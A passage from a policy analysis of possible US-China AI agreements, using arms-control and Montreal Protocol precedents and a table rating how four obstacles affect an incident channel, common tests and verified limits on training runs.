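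Negotiations can be quick, however. The Washington Naval Treaty took only three months, partly because the American secretary of state opened the conference by naming the ships he wanted each country to scrap. In July 1963, after years of failed talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished a treaty banning most nuclear tests in less than two weeks. They left out underground tests, since banning them would have required inspections. New START took less than a year because the United States and Russia already had experience of inspecting each other. Political disagreement caused much of the delay in the longer negotiations.

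Governments can also restrain themselves while they negotiate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union largely stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. They had no treaty or inspectors, and the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. A similar pause on the largest AI training runs might give governments time to negotiate, but two countries would have to trust each other before they had worked out how to check compliance.

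Another option is to make an agreement easy to update. Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind all members six months after formal notice, without further ratification. An AI agreement could let a technical body revise tests and thresholds in the same way. The United States and China would probably each insist on a veto, so revisions would be quick only when both wanted them.

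### Which obstacle matters for which agreement

Paul Triolo thinks an AI incident channel could stay useful when tension between the US and China is high, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each country can benefit from a warning without trusting the other's long-term promises, so the channel's main obstacle is deciding what counts as an incident. Common tests also require little trust, but models can quickly become too capable for them, as METR's trouble with long tasks shows. A verified limit faces all four obstacles. The commitment problem is probably the worst, because a country that held back could later have nothing left to bargain with against a stronger rival. The ratings in the table are judgements.

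| Obstacle | Incident channel | Common tests | Verified limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about the danger | Greatest: officials must agree on what to report | Serious: they must agree on which abilities are dangerous | Serious: a sceptical government sees mainly the cost |
| Relative gains | Moderate: a warning can reveal what a model can do | Moderate: shared methods may help one side more | Serious: a cap could fix who is ahead |
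| Promises that may not last | Minor: each side loses little if the other leaves | Minor: each can keep testing alone | Greatest: restraint now could mean weakness later |
| Speed | Minor: two presidents can open it without a treaty | Greatest: a test may be obsolete before both approve it | Serious: better training methods weaken the limit during the talks |
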